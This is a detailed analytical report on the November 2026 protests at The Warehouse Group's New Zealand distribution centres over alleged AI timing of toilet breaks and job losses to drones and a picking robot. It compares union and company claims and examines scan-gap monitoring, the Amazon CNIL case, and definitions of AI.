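# The November 2026 protests at The Warehouse Group in New Zealand over workplace monitoring and automation

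## The protests, the company and the union

On Thursday 12 November 2026, several hundred workers at The Warehouse Group's distribution centres in Auckland and Christchurch stopped work and rallied. They objected to monitoring that their union says uses artificial intelligence to time toilet visits, and to stocktaking drones and a picking robot that they fear will eliminate their jobs. The company denies that it tracks bathroom use and says that its scanning technology is not AI, that the drones have not eliminated any roles, and that the robot has not eliminated any permanent roles. The union linked the action to an employment agreement that its members had not yet ratified, and wanted the agreement to protect them when the company introduces new machines.

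### The company and its distribution centres

The Warehouse Group ("the company") runs three New Zealand retail chains: The Warehouse, a discount department store; Warehouse Stationery; and Noel Leeming, which sells electronics and appliances. Stephen Tindall opened the first Warehouse shop in Auckland in 1982, and in the mid-2020s the group sold about NZ$3 billion of goods a year. It is the country's largest retailer if supermarket groups are excluded, though some foreign reports of the protest called it the largest without that qualification. Despite its name, The Warehouse is a chain of shops, and the protesters work in the buildings that supply them.

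A distribution centre is a large warehouse that takes in goods from suppliers, stores them on racks and sends them to shops and online customers. Shops order by the carton or pallet, but an online customer may order a single kettle, which takes far more handling per dollar of sales. Much of a retailer's stock passes through a few such buildings, so a stoppage at one soon affects the stock in shops. Before a one-day strike at the Auckland centre in 2020, the company told customers to expect stock shortages and late deliveries the following week (Newshub, 2020).

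Much of the work in a distribution centre is picking, which means collecting the items in an order from the shelves. The routine is similar across the industry. Software records which items are in each rack and turns incoming orders into a queue of tasks. Each worker carries or wears a barcode scanner that shows which item to collect next, where it is and how many to take. The worker walks or drives there, scans the rack label to confirm the location, scans the item, confirms the quantity and puts the goods in a bin or on a pallet, after which the scanner shows the next task.

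Each scan records the worker's login, the item, the place and the time in a database. The software needs these records to keep the stock count accurate, but a manager can also use them to calculate a pick rate, the number of items or order lines a worker collects per hour.

Richard Parker, the company's chief people officer, openly acknowledged that it monitors efficiency through scanning devices and said that distribution centres around the world have done so for decades. He did not name the devices or the software, or describe what supervisors see on their screens. Tilo (2026) quotes his statement at length in *The Warehouse denies union claims of toilet monitoring at depots*, the fullest account of the dispute in English. The article appeared in *Human Resources Director*, a trade magazine for personnel managers.

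### The union and the collective agreement

Workers First Union ("the union") represents the protesting workers. It was called FIRST Union until recently, and some reports, including Tilo's, still use that name. It organises in shops and distribution centres, and in the spring of 2026 some of its members were on strike at the department store chain Farmers and at IKEA's Auckland store.

Workers First Union expected more than 800 people, including supermarket and distribution centre workers, at a members' meeting in Auckland on 29 October, according to its notice *Election 2026* (2026). It had held nearly 40 such meetings around the country since August. Dennis Maga, the general secretary, described the union as unaffiliated to any party, but said it was explicitly asking members to help change the government at the general election on 7 November because, in his view, the governing coalition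 had spent three years attacking union members. The Warehouse stoppage came five days after the election.

A collective agreement is a written employment agreement between a union and an employer. It sets pay and conditions for the union's members in the jobs it lists. If both sides agree, it can also cover matters such as rosters, breaks, redundancy pay and what happens when the employer brings in new equipment. New Zealand law limits its term to three years, and the two sides bargain for a replacement as the expiry date approaches. If they start bargaining before the old agreement expires, its terms can stay in force for up to a year while they negotiate. The union may sign the new agreement only if its members ratify it.

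Union members can veto an agreement at the end of the process by refusing to ratify it. In November 2026, Hayley Courtney, the union's organiser at The Warehouse, said in a Facebook statement, which Tilo quotes, that workers were taking strike action for employment security, including a contractual assurance that the company could not readily replace them when it introduces new technology. She said that ratifying the agreement without any such protection would be like "signing their own death warrant".

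### Rally, picket or strike

Accounts describe the events of 12 November differently. Tilo, drawing on the public broadcaster Radio New Zealand (RNZ), writes that workers "rallied". The foreign press wrote of protests. In the United States, the Labor Heritage Foundation, which collects picket signs, reprinted an RNZ photograph, which Phillips (2026) captioned in *PICKET SIGN OF THE WEEK* as showing staff "on the picket line" in Auckland. Courtney spoke of strike action. Only World Socialist Web Site's *Wave of strikes in New Zealand amid political crisis* (2026) gives a length, reporting that the workers struck for 24 hours.

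All of these can be true of the same day. A strike is a refusal to work, and a picket is a gathering at the gate, which is usually shorter. Less than two weeks earlier, Workers First Union's *IKEA strike action to intensify with full-day strike and haka* (2026) announced a strike from 12:01am to 11:59pm on Sunday 1 November, with a picket from 1pm to 4pm and a haka, a Māori ceremonial dance, at 2pm. A reporter who came to the gate during the picket would have seen a rally. The action at The Warehouse probably followed a similar pattern.

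I would treat the figure of 24 hours as likely but not settled, since it comes only from the World Socialist Web Site, which has strong politics. The site is published by a Trotskyist movement, the International Committee of the Fourth International, and regards union leaders as holding back the workers they represent. In its article, it criticises the union for "merely" asking for some protection against job losses. But that bias has no obvious bearing on the number of hours, and a full day matches both the union's practice at IKEA and the Auckland strike of 2020.

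The same article gives the date as 12 November in its text but 13 November in the caption to its photograph of the strikers. Tilo, writing on the 13th, also places the rallies on Thursday the 12th. The photograph may have been taken on Friday, since a strike that began partway through Thursday would have run into the next day, but it is equally plausible that the caption is wrong.

Tilo puts turnout at "several hundred", and other reports put it at "more than 300". The two figures are consistent, but "more than 300" has less independent support than the number of reports suggests, because the Russian and Chinese articles that give it both took it from the British newspaper *The Independent*. The World Socialist Web Site also gives "over 300", without a source. None of these reports gives separate figures for Auckland and Christchurch.

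The reports also do not give the number of people who work at the two sites, so the share of the workforce that walked out is unknown. In Auckland, about 270 workers joined the 2020 strike, and about 300 were covered by the agreement that expired in 2021. If about 300 people took part across both cities in 2026, either the Auckland membership has since shrunk or many members did not take part. The reports do not show which, and a rough crowd count could also explain the difference.

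### How far the bargaining had got

The company and the union were evidently still negotiating in mid-November. New Zealand law allows strikes mainly during collective bargaining, so a lawful strike over job security suggests that talks were under way. Courtney's remark about ratifying "this agreement" also suggests that members had seen a text or expected to see one soon. On RNZ's *Midday Report*, she declined to say more about the toilet complaint because, she said, the union and the company were still in discussions. She said she had been pursuing that complaint for eight months, since about March, so it predated the walkout.

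The coverage of the talks does not mention when the previous agreement expired, whether the company had made a final offer, or whether members had already voted one down. It is also unclear whether a single agreement covers both cities.

Pay is also absent from the recorded demands at The Warehouse, which concern automation, monitoring and what happens to people who lose their jobs. There may well have been a pay claim too, but nobody on either side is quoted about one. The World Socialist Web Site lists other strikes in the weeks around the election, and most of those for which it gives a cause were about money. At Farmers, 94 percent of workers rejected a 2.5 percent rise when inflation was 3.7 percent, and more than 1,300 of them walked out for two hours on 24 October and again on 26 November. Kiwibank staff struck on four days over an offer of 2.25 percent. IKEA workers wanted the weekend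 rates that the company pays in Australia.

### The strikes of 2020 and 2021

Workers at the Auckland distribution centre had already gone on strike in November 2020, for 24 hours from midnight on a Monday, after a vote the previous Friday. Inside Retail, a trade publication, put their number at about 270. The union, quoted by Newshub, said they struck because bargaining had broken down and they were frustrated with the company's attempts at restructuring.

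Courtney was the union's organiser then too. Her main accusation was that the company used large numbers of labour-hire workers, who are employed by an agency and supplied to the site, to escape an employer's responsibilities. She said the company had worked them hard through the surge in online orders during the Covid-19 pandemic, then got rid of them without notice or reason.

In June 2020 the company had announced a restructure that would remove about 1,000 jobs, according to RNZ's *Warehouse boss denies poor communication over job cuts* (2020). Courtney said distribution workers were watching the company make hundreds of shop staff redundant while they themselves rushed stock in and out of trucks at a pace they had never seen. So the fear of losing work to a reorganisation was already part of the dispute six years before the drones and the robot, although the union then blamed management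 and agencies rather than machines.

The next strike came a year later, on Tuesday 16 November 2021. 1News reported in *Some Warehouse distribution centre workers striking today* (2021) that the collective agreement had expired in June and that talks on a new one had lasted six months. The union said the main cause of the strike was the "drawn out" negotiations. Wages were in dispute, and much of the remaining disagreement was about the pandemic: the company's plan to require vaccination of all staff, its rules on testing, and how well it cleaned the building.

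There had been four confirmed Covid-19 cases at the centre, according to a union statement on Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Courtney said the company had written to the union the week before, giving high-risk employees and those who lived with someone at high risk two days' notice to return to work or lose their pay. She said a state scheme would have subsidised their wages while they stayed at home. The union wrote back to object, and Courtney said the company's actions were not those of "a fair and reasonable employer".

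The 2020 and 2021 reports mention only Auckland, so the 2026 stoppage, which included Christchurch, appears to have been the most widespread of the three. All three took place in November, when a retailer's distribution centres stock the shops for Christmas and a lost day does the most harm. The union does not give the season as its reason in any of these reports, but the timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

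Courtney and the company have negotiated with each other repeatedly, and both had good reason to make their public statements in 2026 with the negotiations in mind. A strong accusation puts pressure on an employer during bargaining, and a flat denial protects the employer's position. Both sides therefore had something to gain from their statements, but that is not evidence that either side's statements are untrue.

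### How the story travelled

RNZ appears to have broken the story, since every other account traces back to it or to *The Independent*. Judging by the wording of a link to it, RNZ's headline began with the company's denial of the most lurid claim, that staff had been defecating in the aisles. Tilo's headline began with a denial that toilet visits were monitored, so readers in New Zealand saw the allegations and the denials together.

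*The Independent* followed on 13 November with an article that included Parker's statement and quotes from workers. One, who had worked at the distribution centre for 23 years, said people, not robots, should be doing these jobs. Within about a day the story had spread to other languages, in articles that placed the denial lower down.

The Russian news site Lenta.ru published its version the same afternoon, under the headline *Боящиеся ходить в туалет из-за ИИ-слежки работники вышли на протест* (2026) ("Workers afraid to go to the toilet because of AI surveillance came out in protest"). The opening sentence applies a Russian word for "allegedly" to the claim that workers relieved themselves between the racks, but not to the AI surveillance. Parker's reply, including the statement that the technology is not AI, starts in the fourth paragraph.

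On 14 November the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) published a longer account, *新西兰最大零售商The Warehouse爆发员工抗议* (2026), which the portal Sina republished. The second half of its headline says roughly that AI now manages even the time staff spend on the toilet. The text is more careful and presents this as an accusation by employees. It gives Parker nearly as much room as Courtney and includes the company's claim that it has added three temporary jobs in stocktaking, although the company's side comes in the seventh of nine paragraphs.

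The same day, a Telugu-language Indian site published *వాష్‌ రూమ్‌ విషయంలోనూ ఏఐ గోల తప్పట్లేదు* (Kumar, 2026), whose title means roughly that there is no getting away from AI even in the washroom. Kumar opens with a general worry that employers are turning tools meant to improve performance into a means of watching every movement, then gives the New Zealand company as an example.

Neither Lenta.ru nor IT之家 mentions a strike or an agreement awaiting ratification. Both report the fear of layoffs, and IT之家 adds Courtney's point that workers do not oppose new technology but want their future work protected. Their readers would have learned of an outcry over AI in the toilets, but not that it was part of a contract negotiation with a specific demand.

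The number of outlets that covered the story adds little to the evidence, because the foreign articles rest on what the union, a few workers and the company had already told two newsrooms. They included no documents and no new witnesses from inside the distribution centres. After the international coverage, the claim that AI timed toilet visits remained as disputed as on the first day.

### After 12 November

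None of these reports mentions a settlement, a ratification vote, an official inquiry into the monitoring or any other outcome. The latest, a World Socialist Web Site article of 3 December, covers other disputes into the last days of November, including second walkouts at Farmers and further stoppages at Kiwibank, but for The Warehouse it records only the strike of 12 November. Employers and unions often settle without telling the press, so the dispute may have ended by early December.

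## What the union says and what the company says

Nearly all public information about conditions inside the two distribution centres comes from Hayley Courtney, speaking for the union, and Richard Parker, speaking for the company. Tilo is the main source for their statements. *The Independent* published Courtney's fullest account of the toilet complaint, and the retellings by IT之家 and Lenta.ru agree on its substance.

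### The union's case

Courtney said that AI tracks how long workers spend in the toilet. In IT之家's version, she mentioned this along with the company's other new technology, including a large picking robot and drones that had taken over part of the stock counting. She presented the surveillance and automation as parts of one change in how the company runs its distribution centres.

She said some workers put off going to the toilet for so long that they had accidents. IT之家 reports her as saying that people had found excrement on the floor, that this had happened several times, and that anyone driven to that point must have been deeply embarrassed. Some of the coverage gave a different impression. Tilo's opening sentence says the union claimed workers were "forced to urinate and defecate in the aisles", which could mean they chose a spot between the racks because they were afraid to walk any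 further. In the account that IT之家 translates, they held on and lost control. That could have happened without a ban on toilet visits if some workers were afraid of what would follow if they went.

Courtney also told RNZ that supervisors and managers had followed people to the toilet and told them off for exercising "a fundamental right", which she called "absolutely ludicrous". By November she had been pursuing the matter for eight months, and according to IT之家 she said things improved after she objected firmly. She may have meant that supervisors stopped following people, that the incidents on the floor became rarer, or both. Either way, by her account the worst of it happened some time before the strike.

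Courtney said that the drones had already shrunk the stock-counting team and that the company was installing a large robot at the Auckland site. Tilo describes the robot as packing small items for new orders, while IT之家 describes it as picking them. Courtney called job losses "inevitable" but told RNZ, "We're not trying to kill the robot or AI by any means." She wanted "some protection" for workers when jobs go, such as redeployment to other areas and help finding meaningful work within the company.

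She said the protection matters now because some of the workers had been with the company for 15 to 30 years and unemployment was at an 11-year high, so they would struggle to find work elsewhere. This is also the background to her "death warrant" remark.

In IT之家's version, the worker of 23 years' standing asked whether he or she looked like a robot and answered "of course not". IT之家 adds that employees felt the company cared more about its robots than about them. The worker objects to giving the jobs to a robot at all, which goes further than Courtney, who accepts that the robot is coming and is bargaining over what happens to the people around it. Such differences are common in these disputes, since an organiser has to ask for terms an employer could agree to.

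### The company's case

Parker said the company was "shocked and appalled" by the claim that its staff urinate and defecate on the floor at work, and added, "This has never happened." He said the company does not track bathroom use and had made this clear to staff.

Parker did not deny that the company monitors efficiency through scanning devices, but said the technology is not AI and "has nothing to do with bathroom use". On his account, the union has given a frightening new name to a tool the industry has used for decades. If he is right, any worker who put off going to the toilet for fear of the scanner was acting on a mistaken belief that the company had already tried to correct.

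Parker said that no roles had been lost because of the stocktaking drones, and that no permanent position had become redundant because of "goods-to-person automation", machinery that brings stored items to a worker at a fixed station. He said the company had three more temporary roles "in this area" than before.

He also argued that the drones make the stock records more accurate, which helps customers, and remove the need for people to work at height in machinery every night. The safety argument is probably his most persuasive to the workers, because it concerns the stock counters whose jobs the union wants to protect. None of the three outlets reports a union response to that argument.

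Parker said that employees were doing an "excellent job" of learning new skills and working with the new technology. He said that "no employer can guarantee what roles will look like in the future", but that the company would always consult its staff and look to retrain and redeploy people wherever it could, in line with its obligations. A retailer cannot know what its distribution centres will need in five or ten years, and a firm promise to keep particular jobs might oblige it to pay for work nobody needs.

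### Claims that contradict each other

Courtney says that the incidents on the floor happened several times, and Parker says that they never happened. One of them must be wrong, unless Parker was denying only that staff relieve themselves on the floor deliberately or habitually, which would leave room for accidents. That reading is possible but unlikely, because a company that knew of accidents would have had good reason not to say "never".

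Both of them may still be sincere. An executive at head office learns of such an incident only if somebody reports it, and a worker who has just had an accident at work has good reason to clean up and tell no one. Courtney says that the union does not know who was involved or exactly what happened. She may be wrong about the cause even if there was a mess on the floor, because the mess does not show whether fear of being timed had anything to do with it.

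### Claims that may both be true

Courtney says that AI times toilet visits, and Parker says that the company does not track them. In this case, a single set of events could fit most of what both say, even though their accounts also seem to contradict each other directly.

A hypothetical example shows how the two statements could be compatible. Suppose a worker scans one item at 10:02 and the next at 10:14. The software records both times but not the reason for the gap. A supervisor asks about the twelve minutes, the worker explains that it was a toilet break, and the supervisor replies that it was too long. The worker could accurately tell colleagues that the scanner had led to a reprimand for going to the toilet, and as they repeated the story it might well become "they are timing us". The company could still accurately state that it has no system for tracking bathroom use. Neither Courtney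 nor Parker has publicly described such an exchange.

The allegation that supervisors followed people to the toilet does not depend on scanners, because a supervisor can watch somebody leave an aisle. Parker does not respond to it in the parts of his statement that Tilo, IT之家 and Lenta.ru published. This omission is weak evidence that the allegation is true, because reporters seldom print a statement in full and Parker may have thought his general denial covered it. If supervisors did follow people, they may have acted on their own initiative and against the company's wishes. Courtney's report that matters improved after she objected would fit that explanation, because a site manager can tell supervisors to stop without changing any software. Her report would fit equally well if the company had been using its scan records more aggressively and then eased off.

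Parker's statement that the company had told staff it does not track bathroom use is also compatible with the union's complaint, because workers may not believe the assurance, especially if a supervisor has recently asked one of them about an absence.

### Claims that turn on a word

Parker and Courtney seem to mean different things by "AI". Parker's denial is about the scanning technology. In the published parts of his statement, he does not say whether the drones use AI, though IT之家 and Lenta.ru both report Courtney as saying that they do. Courtney uses the term loosely, as many people do, for all the new machines and software. They could therefore agree on what the scanning devices do and still disagree about whether to call them AI.

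Whether the technology is called AI makes little difference to a worker whose supervisor has told them off. But the union's use of the term gave Parker an easy way to reject the accusation for the company, by saying the technology is not AI. That reply leaves open whether anyone uses the records to question absences.

The disagreement over jobs depends on the words "lost" and "redundant". A worker is made redundant when the employer ends their job because it no longer needs the position. Courtney's claim is about the size of a team, which can shrink without any redundancies. Neither side has given the real numbers, but in an invented example, ten people count stock at night before the drones arrive. Afterwards, two of them retire and the company does not replace them, and three more move to picking. Courtney might say the team has fallen from ten to five, and Parker might say the company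 has made nobody redundant. Whether five roles were "lost" depends on whether a role means a place in the stock team or a job with the company.

Parker also worded his two assurances differently. About the drones, he said broadly that no roles had been lost. About the goods-to-person machinery, he said that no permanent position had been made redundant, which leaves out temporary and agency workers. He may not have intended a distinction, but the union has raised insecure work at this site before. In 2020, according to a union release on Scoop, members voted to strike after the company rejected attempts in bargaining to give labour-hire workers a route into secure jobs. In 2021, another statement on Scoop listed precarious work and short-term contracts among the union's unresolved complaints. The number of such workers at the Auckland centre in 2026 is not public, but if the centre still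 relies on them, the company could use fewer of them or let their contracts run out without making any permanent position redundant.

The three additional temporary roles are hard to interpret for a similar reason. IT之家 takes "this area" to mean stocktaking, but in Tilo's article the phrase comes between remarks about goods-to-person automation and drones, so it could refer to either. Parker did not say whether the temporary workers are there to help install the new equipment, cover the Christmas peak or fill places that permanent staff have left.

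In much of the argument about jobs, Parker and Courtney are also talking about different periods. Parker's denials concern what has happened so far, while Courtney mainly fears what will happen once the robot, which the company was still installing in November, is fully in operation. Both could be right, because the machines could have led to no redundancies among permanent staff so far and still lead to some later.

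### The evidence each side has offered

The union has offered the word of its organiser, Courtney, who knows the Auckland site well but does not claim to have seen the incidents. The coverage includes no dates, no locations within the buildings and no number more exact than "several". No worker in it describes being followed or having an accident, and the worker with 23 years' service spoke about robots. The union has not published any warning letter, supervisor's message or picture of a scanner screen that mentions time in the toilet.

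Some of these omissions are understandable, since few people would want to tell a reporter that they had soiled themselves at work, and Courtney was still in talks with the company. But the evidence is still needed. Her claim that supervisors follow workers to the toilet and tell them off should be the easiest to support, because each incident would involve at least two people and a worker could describe it anonymously without much embarrassment.

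The company has offered a senior executive's categorical denial, which carries some weight because a single credible witness or cleaning record could disprove it and badly embarrass the company. Parker's narrow claim that automation has made no permanent position redundant is likely to be true, because it would also be easy to disprove. The union would probably know of any member who had lost a permanent job that way and would have every incentive to say so, but Courtney pointed to a smaller team without alleging any dismissal.

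The company has given less evidence about monitoring. No public description of the current system, or data from it, has come to light. The company could show what a supervisor sees on the screen, what instructions supervisors have about unexplained absences, how long it keeps the records and whether anyone has been disciplined because of them. It could also give the stock team's headcount before and after the drones were introduced.

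The only public detail about the company's software comes from an undated trade profile, Supply Chain Digital's *The Warehouse Group*. At the time, the company was introducing a warehouse management system, the software behind the scanners, from Manhattan Associates. The profile also quotes Foord, speaking for the company, who said it had built automation into one of its larger distribution centres many years earlier and was looking for ways to make it "smarter". So the robot of 2026 continues a long-standing company policy. The profile does not show whether the company still uses the system or which reports its managers draw from it, so it does not settle the argument about toilets.

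### The four questions in dispute

Without a witness or a record from inside the buildings, nobody outside them can settle whether the incidents on the floor happened. The rest of the dispute comes down to four questions on which evidence from elsewhere can help:

1. Are the scanning devices AI, and can their records reveal a toilet break even if the company never set out to track one?
2. Can close monitoring of work rates lead people to put off going to the toilet, or harm them in other ways?
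3. Have the drones and the picking robot cost jobs, and are they likely to do so once they are fully in use?
4. Do the company's existing legal duties, together with its stated intention to consult, retrain and redeploy, protect workers well enough, or do they need a guarantee in the collective agreement?

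## Whether scanning devices are AI and whether they can show toilet breaks

The kind of scanning system Richard Parker describes is probably not AI by most definitions, but it can still show that a worker stopped for eight minutes. A barcode reader records when each task ended, and people who pick orders may scan something at least once a minute, so a supervisor can tell from the times that a worker was absent, though not where the worker went.

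### From a scan to a score

The Warehouse Group has not described its own system, but the basic method is similar across the industry. The login attached to each scan identifies the worker. *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, an article about Amazon's French warehouses on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, explains that Amazon separates "direct" tasks, such as storing, picking and packing, which workers do with a scanner in hand, from "indirect" ones, such as moving bins or training a new colleague. Someone who is training a colleague may not scan anything for an hour, so the software has to take account of the type of task before it counts a gap between scans as idleness.

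During direct tasks, the software calculates the scan gap, which is the time between two successive scans by the same worker, whatever the reason for it. Most of a normal gap is spent working, such as walking to the next rack, reaching for a carton or looking for a misplaced item. Headsets that direct workers by voice, like those Woolworths uses in its Australian warehouses, can produce similar records because the worker speaks a code at each location instead of scanning it.

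To judge whether a gap is long, the employer needs an expected time for the task. An engineer can set one by timing experienced workers with a stopwatch and adjusting for how fast they seemed to be working. The engineer can also break the job into small movements and add up the standard times for each from published tables. Alternatively, the employer can use an average from its own past scan records. More careful standards vary with the distance walked and the weight of the goods. A flat hourly rate makes workers look slow when they are assigned heavy cartons at the far end of the building.

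Engineers usually add an allowance for personal needs, fatigue and unavoidable delays. The personal part, for using the toilet and drinking water, is often around 5 percent of working time. A standard based on past averages may include such an allowance even if nobody chose it, provided the records include the minutes people spent away. If workers then skip toilet visits to keep up, the average rises, and the next target may rise with it.

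The rest is simple arithmetic. The software divides the worker's pick rate by the target to get a percentage. It may also list long gaps separately. If a gap exceeds a limit a manager has set, an alert appears on a supervisor's screen.

What happens next depends more on people than on software. The supervisor may check whether the scanner has broken, raise the absence at the end of the shift, start a formal warning or do nothing. So two sites with identical software could feel very different to work in.

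### An invented example

Suppose the target is 120 picks an hour, or one every 30 seconds, and a worker who keeps exactly that pace takes an eight-minute toilet break, including the walk. In the remaining 52 minutes, the worker makes 104 picks, or 86.7 percent of the target. The log contains one gap of a little over eight minutes, because the next scan comes only when the worker has finished the next pick. To reach 120, the worker would have to make a pick every 26 seconds during those 52 minutes, about 15 percent faster than the normal pace.

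An employer can treat the same toilet visit much more leniently by building an allowance into the target or averaging over a whole shift. In the table, the allowance is 5 percent and the shift contains seven and a half hours of picking, with one toilet visit.

| How the employer calculates the score | Target | Picks made | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, no allowance | 120 | 104 | 86.7% |
| One hour, 5% allowance | 114 | 104 | 91.2% |
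| Whole shift, no allowance | 900 | 884 | 98.2% |
| Whole shift, 5% allowance | 855 | 884 | 103.4% |

The same worker, on the same day, is either 13 percent short of the target or 3 percent ahead of it, depending on how the score is calculated. With both the allowance and the longer average, the score would still be 101.5 percent after a second eight-minute toilet visit. An employer could quite easily measure pace without penalising toilet visits.

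None of these choices removes the gap from the log. A supervisor who looks only at shift averages would probably never notice it, but one who sorts the day's gaps by length might see it near the top of the list. The visit sets off an alert if the limit is five minutes. If the limit is ten, it does so only when the nearest toilet is a couple of minutes further away, which in a very large building could depend on the worker's aisle.

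The system in this example has not recorded a toilet visit, but it could come closer to doing so. In some software, workers choose a code for time away from direct tasks, and a code for personal breaks would make the record fairly explicit. A supervisor who asks about a gap and writes down the answer may also record a toilet visit that the scanner did not. If a worker is away for eight minutes at about the same times every day, a manager might interpret the pattern, rightly or wrongly, as a medical problem.

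This makes Parker's statement that the technology "has nothing to do with bathroom use" hard to assess. The statement may be accurate about why the company bought the system and how it tells supervisors to use it, but it would be too strong as a description of what scan records can reveal.

### Amazon's French warehouses

The best-documented case of an employer measuring scan gaps comes from France. In November 2019 the French data protection authority, CNIL, inspected the Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar sites of Amazon France Logistique, the subsidiary that manages Amazon's large warehouses in the country. According to Wolters Kluwer, the two sites had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers between them. Supervisors there could look up a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions.

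CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the authority's summary of its decision, describes three indicators that it considered unlawful:

- "Stow Machine Gun" signalled an error when a worker storing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the one before.
- "Idle time" signalled that a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signalled an interruption of between one and ten minutes.

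Idle time appeared as a blue bar on the supervisor's dashboard. According to Wolters Kluwer, Amazon told the regulator that idle time was typically caused by a technical fault, a worker needing help with the task, or excessive unauthorised breaks. So Amazon regarded a gap in the scans as a possible sign that a worker had taken a break. Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to discuss retraining if a worker built up too much idle time or if their weekly performance fell by more than 10 percent. Disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed.

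On 27 December 2023, CNIL fined the subsidiary €32 million. It accepted that Amazon's business could justify using scanners and that supervisors needed to know what was happening on the floor. It objected to the two inactivity indicators because a worker might have to justify any interruption, however short, when Amazon already had plenty of other real-time information for managing quality and safety. CNIL also objected that Amazon kept all the data and indicators for every worker for 31 days, although weekly totals would have been enough for planning and appraisal. The decision also covered separate failings, such as weak security for the video surveillance software.

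Amazon replied that the conclusions were factually incorrect and that warehouse management systems are standard in the industry, much as Parker would argue in 2026. It said the idle-time indicator helped its teams find safety problems and faults in the supply chain. But it promised to drop Stow Machine Gun and to raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. A 15-minute absence would have set off the indicator at the old threshold but not at the new one, with no change to the scanners.

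Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned much of the decision. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of European administrative courts, reports that the judges found all three indicators lawful. They held that the indicators went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or conditions. The judges agreed with CNIL that Amazon had no good reason to keep the indicators for 31 days, and cut the fine to €15 million.

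The court and the regulator, CNIL, seem to have understood the shorter indicator, latency, differently. CNIL wrote of constant monitoring of any interruption, even a very short one. According to *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, the court treated the latency indicator as covering only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks. It considered the idle-time indicator proportionate because only more than ten consecutive minutes of inactivity triggered it, and because it did not govern workers' legally required breaks.

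On the court's reading, the eight-minute visit in the invented example would not have set off either inactivity indicator if it came in the middle of a work period. A worker who returned a few minutes late from a scheduled break because of a queue for the toilet would have been more likely to set one off. A supervisor could have seen either absence in the scan times.

The appeal makes the French case a weaker precedent for the union than the original fine suggested, and neither ruling is binding in New Zealand. But the appeal was about the law, and Amazon defended its reasons for measuring inactivity without denying that it did so. The case is therefore good evidence that a scanning system can measure inactivity, though it doesn't show how The Warehouse Group uses its own system.

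### Amazon's "time off task" rule

In the United States, Amazon has used a measure called "time off task", which adds up the minutes when a worker is on the clock but the system registers no activity. It can therefore flag a worker who takes only short breaks. If a system counted every gap, four eight-minute toilet visits would add up to 32 minutes in a shift, although none of them would have triggered Amazon's ten-minute indicator in France.

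In 2022 the news site Motherboard published internal documents from Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island, New York. They set out a written warning for a worker who reached 30 minutes of time off task in a day, and dismissal for a worker who reached 30 minutes on three days within a year or 120 minutes in a single day. The documents appear to describe the rule before June 2021, when Dave Clark, then head of Amazon's consumer business, announced that the company would average time off task over a longer period. Clark said the measure was mainly meant to find problems with equipment and processes, and only secondarily to identify underperforming workers.

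Averaging helps a worker who has one bad day, as the shift-long scores in the invented example suggest. It helps much less with a bowel condition or a pregnancy, because those workers may need more time every day. To accommodate them, an employer would have to make an individual exception or use a more generous threshold.

Amazon workers still complain about the measure. For *Amazon workers in coventry*, a feature in a student newspaper, Redman (2026) interviewed Galen Zavala Sherby, an Amazon delivery station worker who had travelled to England from the United States. Zavala Sherby said that Amazon monitors employees with cameras and "time off task", and uses the system to punish the slowest 5 percent. This is one worker's account, and it may conflate inactivity and speed, which Amazon could measure separately. If Amazon does rank people in this way, some workers will always be in the bottom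 5 percent, however fast everyone becomes, and a toilet visit lowers a worker's rank unless colleagues take about as long.

### Whether such systems are AI

The indicators Amazon used in France compared the time between scans with a number someone had chosen. A programmer could have written this kind of software decades ago. Whether it counts as AI depends partly on the definition. The most widely used definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that includes New Zealand.

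The OECD's *What is AI?* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for an explicit or implicit objective, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence a physical or virtual environment. Systems differ in how independently they operate and whether they keep adapting after deployment. Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends largely on the meaning of "infers". The OECD uses the word both for producing an output from an input and for the earlier stage of building a model from data, and it acknowledges that no clear line separates AI from other software.

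The European Union's AI Act uses a closely related definition. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are meant to make it more precise, though they say a complete list of AI systems is impossible. The guidelines do not apply in New Zealand, but they are more specific than the OECD about what counts as AI, so it helps to apply both to four kinds of monitoring software.

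The simplest system uses a fixed threshold. A manager sets a limit of, say, ten minutes, and the software raises an alert when the gap between scans exceeds it. According to Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, a law firm's summary, the guidelines exclude software that carries out predefined operations without learning, reasoning or modelling. The OECD definition is slightly more open to argument because it can cover systems whose rules were written by people, but its word "infers" would have to be read very loosely to include comparing two numbers. If The Warehouse Group's system does nothing more than this, Parker is right that it is not AI.

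Whether a statistical forecast of task times counts as AI depends on the method and the definition used. Suppose the software predicts how long a pick should take from thousands of earlier picks. If it only averages them, the European guidelines would probably exclude it. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), another law firm's summary, gives the similar example of a program that estimates future stock prices from a mean. A more elaborate forecast might estimate separate effects for distance, weight and shelf height. That involves deriving a model from data, which the OECD describes as part of inference, so the forecast could be AI under the OECD's definition but fall outside, or near the edge of, what the European guidelines count as AI.

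A learned model that flags workers is a much clearer case of AI, and both definitions would normally cover it. An employer might train one on past records to predict who will miss next week's target or to pick out unusual patterns of work. The training process derives the rule for flagging a person from examples, rather than someone writing it. The result could also be harder to challenge than a threshold, since a supervisor may be unable to explain why the model flagged someone.

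Software that recognises people or their movements in video is also AI under either definition. It could reveal toilet visits far more directly than a scanner, by showing who walked through which door. Tilo's account of the dispute does not mention cameras, and Courtney's published complaint does not depend on them.

Parker also pointed out that distribution centres have used this technology for decades. The European guidelines partly support this kind of argument, because they treat long and settled use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a critique from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, calls this reasoning bizarre and argues that a system's age should be irrelevant. The OECD's example of optical character recognition supports the critique. This software, which reads printed text, relies on textbook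 AI methods, but most people stopped thinking of it as AI once it became familiar.

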